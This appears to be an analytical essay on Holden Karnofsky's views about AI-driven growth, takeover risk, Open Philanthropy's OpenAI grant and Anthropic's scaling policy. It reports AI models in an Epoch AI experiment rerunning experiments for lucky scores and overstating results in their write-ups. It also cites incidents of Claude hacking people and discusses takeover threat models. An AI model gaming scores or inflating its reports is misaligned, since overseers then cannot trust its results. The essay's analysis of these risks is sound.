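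Economists treat this as a question of how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution. In a standard model where automated work has a weight of 95% and grows 100-fold while human work stays the same, the growth in output depends almost entirely on that elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output | Limit with unlimited automated work |
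|---|---|---|
| 0 (the two must go together in fixed proportions) | none | none |
| ½ | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 1 | 79-fold | no limit |

The middle row gives the same answer as the series of steps. Nobody knows the right value for research as a whole, and it probably differs between, say, mathematics and medicine, so economic theory alone can't show whether AI would cause explosive growth. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which economists reviewed, defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and a "plausible economic perspective" from which it would cause such growth, but did not conclude that it would.

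Karnofsky's main reply was that AI need not automate the whole economy, and that it might be enough to automate work on computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Better chips would run more AI, which would design better chips and find more energy to power them. Patel objected that energy and AI might be especially hard to automate, because humanity has made progress on them only recently. Karnofsky answered that the hardest jobs to automate might be those that depend on trust, human company or hands. People may want a human teacher, for example, and taking the cap off a water bottle might be among the last things AI learns. He didn't think such tasks would slow research much.

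Robotics is a problem for this answer. Karnofsky told Patel that robotics was not progressing like AI's work with language or mathematics, yet his short list of things to automate includes robots. Factories, mines and many laboratories need a lot of work by hand.

His other reply is that a huge population of AI thinkers would look for ways around any obstacle. With enough energy and analysis, he said, they could probably simulate many of the experiments they needed. Simulation would work best where scientists already understand the underlying processes, because checking a simulation of a poorly understood process would require real experiments. Karnofsky admits in the post that he has not thoroughly shown how AI would avoid bottlenecks, though he expects further study to support him.

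### Discoveries and growth in 2026

Wiblin counts OpenAI's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry among the year's main evidence of progress. The disproof shows that AI can have important new ideas. But mathematics has few bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof, so a mathematician does not have to wait for a laboratory, a factory or a regulator.

AI research is a better test of Karnofsky's reply, because he expected it to have fewer bottlenecks than most work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a recent human method they had never seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying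 older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. So a person had to check everything, which is itself a bottleneck. Newer models that already knew of the human method still failed to match it fully, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But the experiment compared the models with only one human innovation, and Owen and Bye think the models did far better than those from a year earlier would have.

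AI companies describe much more automation in their own work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic reported that Claude could handle incremental work between major changes of approach, but said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. These accounts fit Epoch's result if AI is much better at carrying out and tuning known methods than at inventing new ones. Such AI could still speed up AI research a great deal, but it would fall short of the full automation that Karnofsky's argument depends on.

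Chips are another of his chosen areas, and the limits there are physical. Wiblin reports that each year the world's computing capacity triples, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. The cost of renting a 2022 chip rose by half in the months after AI agents took off in December 2025. Companies have so far found ways to keep expanding, but AI has not removed the shortage.

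The clearest evidence from elsewhere in science is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, enough for someone who works 45 hours to do about 18% more. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This is what the bottleneck objection predicts when AI speeds up generating ideas more than testing them. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, which may differ from what an outsider would measure.

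Other studies support this conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Almost all the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in science. These researchers work for companies that sell AI and would gain from showing that AI speeds up science, so their reports of its limits are more convincing.

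None of this amounts to explosive growth. The world economy is still growing by a few per cent a year, roughly a tenth of Davidson's 30% threshold. In July, Wiblin expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $200 billion by the end of 2026. Their revenue is growing very fast, but that would be only about 0.2% of world output. A result in discrete geometry adds almost nothing to output by itself. To affect growth, a discovery has to lead to technology that companies build and people use, and each stage can be delayed.

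Karnofsky expected economic growth to lag behind scientific progress, so ordinary growth in 2026 does not refute him. The year's discoveries are not yet evidence for his growth forecast either. If AIs can find ways around bottlenecks, as he hopes, scientists' backlogs should begin to shrink as AI gets better at running or simulating experiments, but in 2026 more scientists reported the opposite.

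## The risk of AI takeover and the OpenAI grant

Karnofsky fears AI takeover because he thinks training by trial and error can give an AI a goal nobody intended, such as putting money into a bank account. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he added that such a system might become so good at pursuing its goal that it would disrupt the whole world to achieve it, and that it would not automatically check whether doing so was good.

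Patel asked how a system could be clever enough to disempower humanity and still have such a stupid goal, when many clever people think hard about what is good. Karnofsky replied, "A lot of them don't." He said that many of the things that make him happy aren't profound, but he could still pursue them very intelligently. Researchers call this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

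Patel then asked whether AI might improve morally, as people sometimes have. Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect it. He thinks human morals have improved partly because people got to know those they had feared or stereotyped, and humans have a lot in common to begin with. A nonhuman mind might reflect just as carefully on its goals and still have goals that are worthless to us.

This argument shows that takeover is possible, but not that it is likely. For a takeover to happen, developers would also have to fail to notice or correct the system's wrong goal, and the system would have to be able to defeat the people who tried to stop it.

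By 2026, models were already doing things their developers did not want. The two models in Epoch AI's experiment tried for lucky scores when their task was to invent a better method. Other cases are harder to interpret, because an outsider can't easily tell a wrong goal from a badly set up task by the behaviour alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), mentions incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude hacked people at random. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back.

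Karnofsky told Patel he doesn't think AI is almost certain to wipe out humanity, though he knows many people who do. One of his reasons is that people have usually been too pessimistic about future technology. In the 1970s, for example, some expected population growth to cause mass famine. Karnofsky thought a careful observer could have noticed even then that people kept finding ways to produce more. This track record is only weak evidence against extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it.

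His later writing shows a deeper disagreement with the pessimists. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless humanity adopts dramatically better safety measures than anyone now plans. He looks for ways to reduce the risk a little at a time. Someone who thinks only drastic measures can work will see little value in most of what he has done since the interview.

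### Success, and a three-month warning

Karnofsky told Patel that success might look much like a continuation of the past 200 years. AI systems would behave as intended and serve as tools, no single person or government would control them all, and people would keep getting richer and, he hoped, wiser.

Patel said this was like chimpanzees hoping to have humans as their tools, when the best they could expect was a nice zoo. Karnofsky granted that the arrangement might not last. After a century of debate, people might decide that AI systems had rights, and some of the systems might vote. Patel asked how voting could work among beings that can be copied at will. Karnofsky said society would have to limit how many copies anyone could make or how many could vote. He hoped that a society that had avoided takeover and tyranny could handle such problems without catastrophe. He described success mostly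 as avoiding disasters and left open who would be in charge in the long run.

Karnofsky thought philanthropists were best at helping new fields grow, which takes decades. Open Philanthropy was funding people to study alignment and AI policy because traditional institutions would not fund them. Many of these people were early in their careers, and he hoped that in 10, 20 or 50 years they would form a field of experts.

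Patel asked what Karnofsky would do if a company were three months from releasing a model that might lead to human-level AI. Karnofsky said he might not have much to offer, and that a lot of his response would be "flailing around and freaking out". He would try to devise a test that could show whether the system was safe or dangerous. If the test showed it was dangerous, he would use the result to argue for a broad slowdown in AI research.

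Both plans now look harder to carry out. Forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to build a field. Karnofsky has also found that tests rarely give a clear answer. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models carried little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* uses the term "grey zone" for this situation, in which a system can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous. Karnofsky expects to be in it for a long time. If he is right, a test run in the last three months would probably not persuade anyone to slow down.

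### Competition and caution

People who become convinced that AI is important often want someone they trust to build it first, which Karnofsky calls the competition frame. In his caution frame, everyone works together to avoid building something that spins out of control. He did not reject competition altogether, but said he was less excited than most newcomers about picking a favourite and helping it race ahead.

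Patel tested this against Karnofsky's comparison of innovation to mining, in which people find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work. If the leading company's progress slows for this reason, the second will be close behind, so helping the more careful one could matter a lot. Karnofsky replied that one miner can still reach the gold long before another. But he also expected several developers to be "hot on each other's heels", which supports Patel's premise. Close rivalry strengthens the case for both frames, because a small push could change who leads, and one careless company could undo everyone else's caution.

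### The grant to OpenAI

By then Open Philanthropy had backed one of the competitors, OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI, then a young non-profit, had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding and a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

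Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

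The grant was much larger than others Open Philanthropy had made to reduce the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. It also said that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, and that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to whatever happened.

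Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It expected the informal relationships between the two staffs to help them communicate. The announcement did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years if it was considering renewal. It does not appear to have published a final review, so outsiders have to answer its three questions from other evidence.

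| Question set in 2017 | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Did the partnership change OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking? | Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about safety and governance, but no specific decision that he changed is public. |
| Is OpenAI still a leading research group? | Yes. |
| Do Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree about the risks? | Karnofsky told Patel that OpenAI was probably more interested in them than the company that would otherwise exist. |

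Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and some people have guessed that he recommended her.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley then lost their seats, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts. Toner said the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively. Even a majority of the board could not keep Altman out, so one seat was probably worth less than Open Philanthropy had hoped.

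### Was the grant a mistake?

Karnofsky answered Patel's question about the grant ten months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall "highly debatable", and said it had also done good things and set some important precedents. He also said that people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions.

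His overall verdict is unclear because the transcript is garbled. It reads, "I don't look back on that grant as one of the better grants", and then "not one of the worse ones". He thought the grant was either one of the better ones, if "don't" is a slip, or neither among the best nor among the worst. He expressed no regret on either reading, but the first fits the context better because he had just said that the board seat brought important benefits, and he went on, "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that had not worked out.

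His critics mainly worry that the grant sped up AI development. One of them, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. The chance of at least one success in n experiments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a $30 million grant gives an organisation with no other money a 26% chance. If the organisation can already afford 200 experiments, another 30 raise its chance from 87% to 90%. The harm done by the grant therefore depends on how much money OpenAI could have raised elsewhere.

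The grant's main defender in that discussion was Dustin Moskovitz, who has a stake in the answer as one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders. He called the urn a bad analogy and put the chance that OpenAI would not have got started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, or received more from its first funders. He noted that those funders, including Elon Musk, had in theory promised up to $1 billion. They might not have paid all of it, but a well-known laboratory with rich backers could probably have replaced $10 million a year. Moskovitz even hoped that taking part had slowed AI down, though he offered little evidence for this.

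Karnofsky was vaguer about the benefits. He said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns, that any one director's influence is hard to prove, and that he was not sure what he could legally share. These claims may all be true, but they give outsiders no way to check whether the partnership achieved its main purpose.

Another criticism is that Open Philanthropy's grant served as an endorsement of OpenAI, which may have encouraged effective altruists to work there and discouraged them from criticising it. One defender on the forum thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best ever, because it bought influence cheaply. But he also guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there. If his guess is even roughly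 right, the endorsement could have done far more harm than the money, even if it influenced only a small share of them.

Other critics think Open Philanthropy's worst mistake was losing its board seat. Its defenders reply that it never had much leverage, since Altman had co-founded OpenAI and had invited Open Philanthropy in. That is a fair defence of Open Philanthropy's later conduct, but it also suggests that the seat was a poor way to control OpenAI in a crisis.

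The public evidence suggests the $30 million itself did little to speed up AI. That evidence doesn't show that the grant succeeded, because its benefits were supposed to come from influence, and nobody has published a clear example of it. Karnofsky also had a personal interest in the question. In 2023 he disclosed that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

### Safety standards and the move to Anthropic

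Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI safety more directly, and chose to work on standards for AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that people worried about very different risks should be able to agree on measuring a risk before deploying a system that carries it.

That year he worked with METR on the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company says which safeguards it needs before its models reach a given level of ability. He hoped such policies would push companies to prepare, give governments practices to turn into law, and build agreement about the dangers. Karnofsky (2023) said in *We're Not Ready* that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, but he had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy.

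Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a month later he began pushing for a major change to it. Earlier versions had given many people the impression that Anthropic would unilaterally stop developing or deploying AI if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment. It now separates the safeguards that the whole industry would need from what Anthropic plans to do alone. It also requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

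Karnofsky's first reason, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic could not have met the next set of requirements in time. People understood these to include protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought the models might well become capable enough for the requirements to apply within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to comply without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

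He also thought the commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work, so its staff were under great pressure to find that the model had not. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions. But he credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because that goal was ambitious but achievable.

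Karnofsky also thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In his view, pausing while the evidence was still ambiguous would make Anthropic look alarmist and could help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind the others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told Time, as reported by PC Gamer, that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky goes further, saying he does not see the race as a coordination problem at all. If some rivals would not want to slow down even if everyone else did, a voluntary agreement can't solve the problem, and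 governments would have to force them to slow down.

This is a real departure from his interview with Patel, in which he was very interested in ways for developers to "work together to avoid disaster". He still prefers an industry-wide pause to going ahead with dangerous systems, and he agrees that society can't leave safety to the companies. But he now works to make one company safer while it stays near the front. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier, which in practice is close to the competition frame.

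The change is less of a reversal if we consider only pausing. METR's 2023 proposal already let a company continue if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to stop them, but it required the company to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was too strong, because he doubts a company could show an immediate danger so clearly.

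Many critics see a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He exempts Karnofsky, whom he found clear and consistent. Another commenter disagrees, quoting an earlier report by Karnofsky in which companies promise to delay AI if they need more time for safeguards. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such promises to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that the same report suggested an escape clause. This is a good defence of his own writing, but not of what his colleagues told people who relied on it. He had also defended ordinary ethical standards to Patel, and keeping promises is one of them.

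Other commenters pointed out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his marriage. This is a good argument for having someone without a financial interest decide when Anthropic should stop, though it doesn't refute Karnofsky's reasons. The new policy requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports only once models are extremely capable. Karnofsky says he would have preferred the requirement to start somewhat earlier, and that Anthropic was already trying to arrange reviews.

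Critics also object that he treats the lack of political support for a slowdown as something Anthropic has to accept, when its leaders could help create that support by saying that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky said he was sad about how little interest there was in strong regulation. Asked by Wiblin to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said it was "probably pretty close to a 0."

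Karnofsky still thinks that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone. He has written a private document about when that would be warranted, and says he may publish a version of it. The old policy at least made a commitment that outsiders could accuse Anthropic of breaking.
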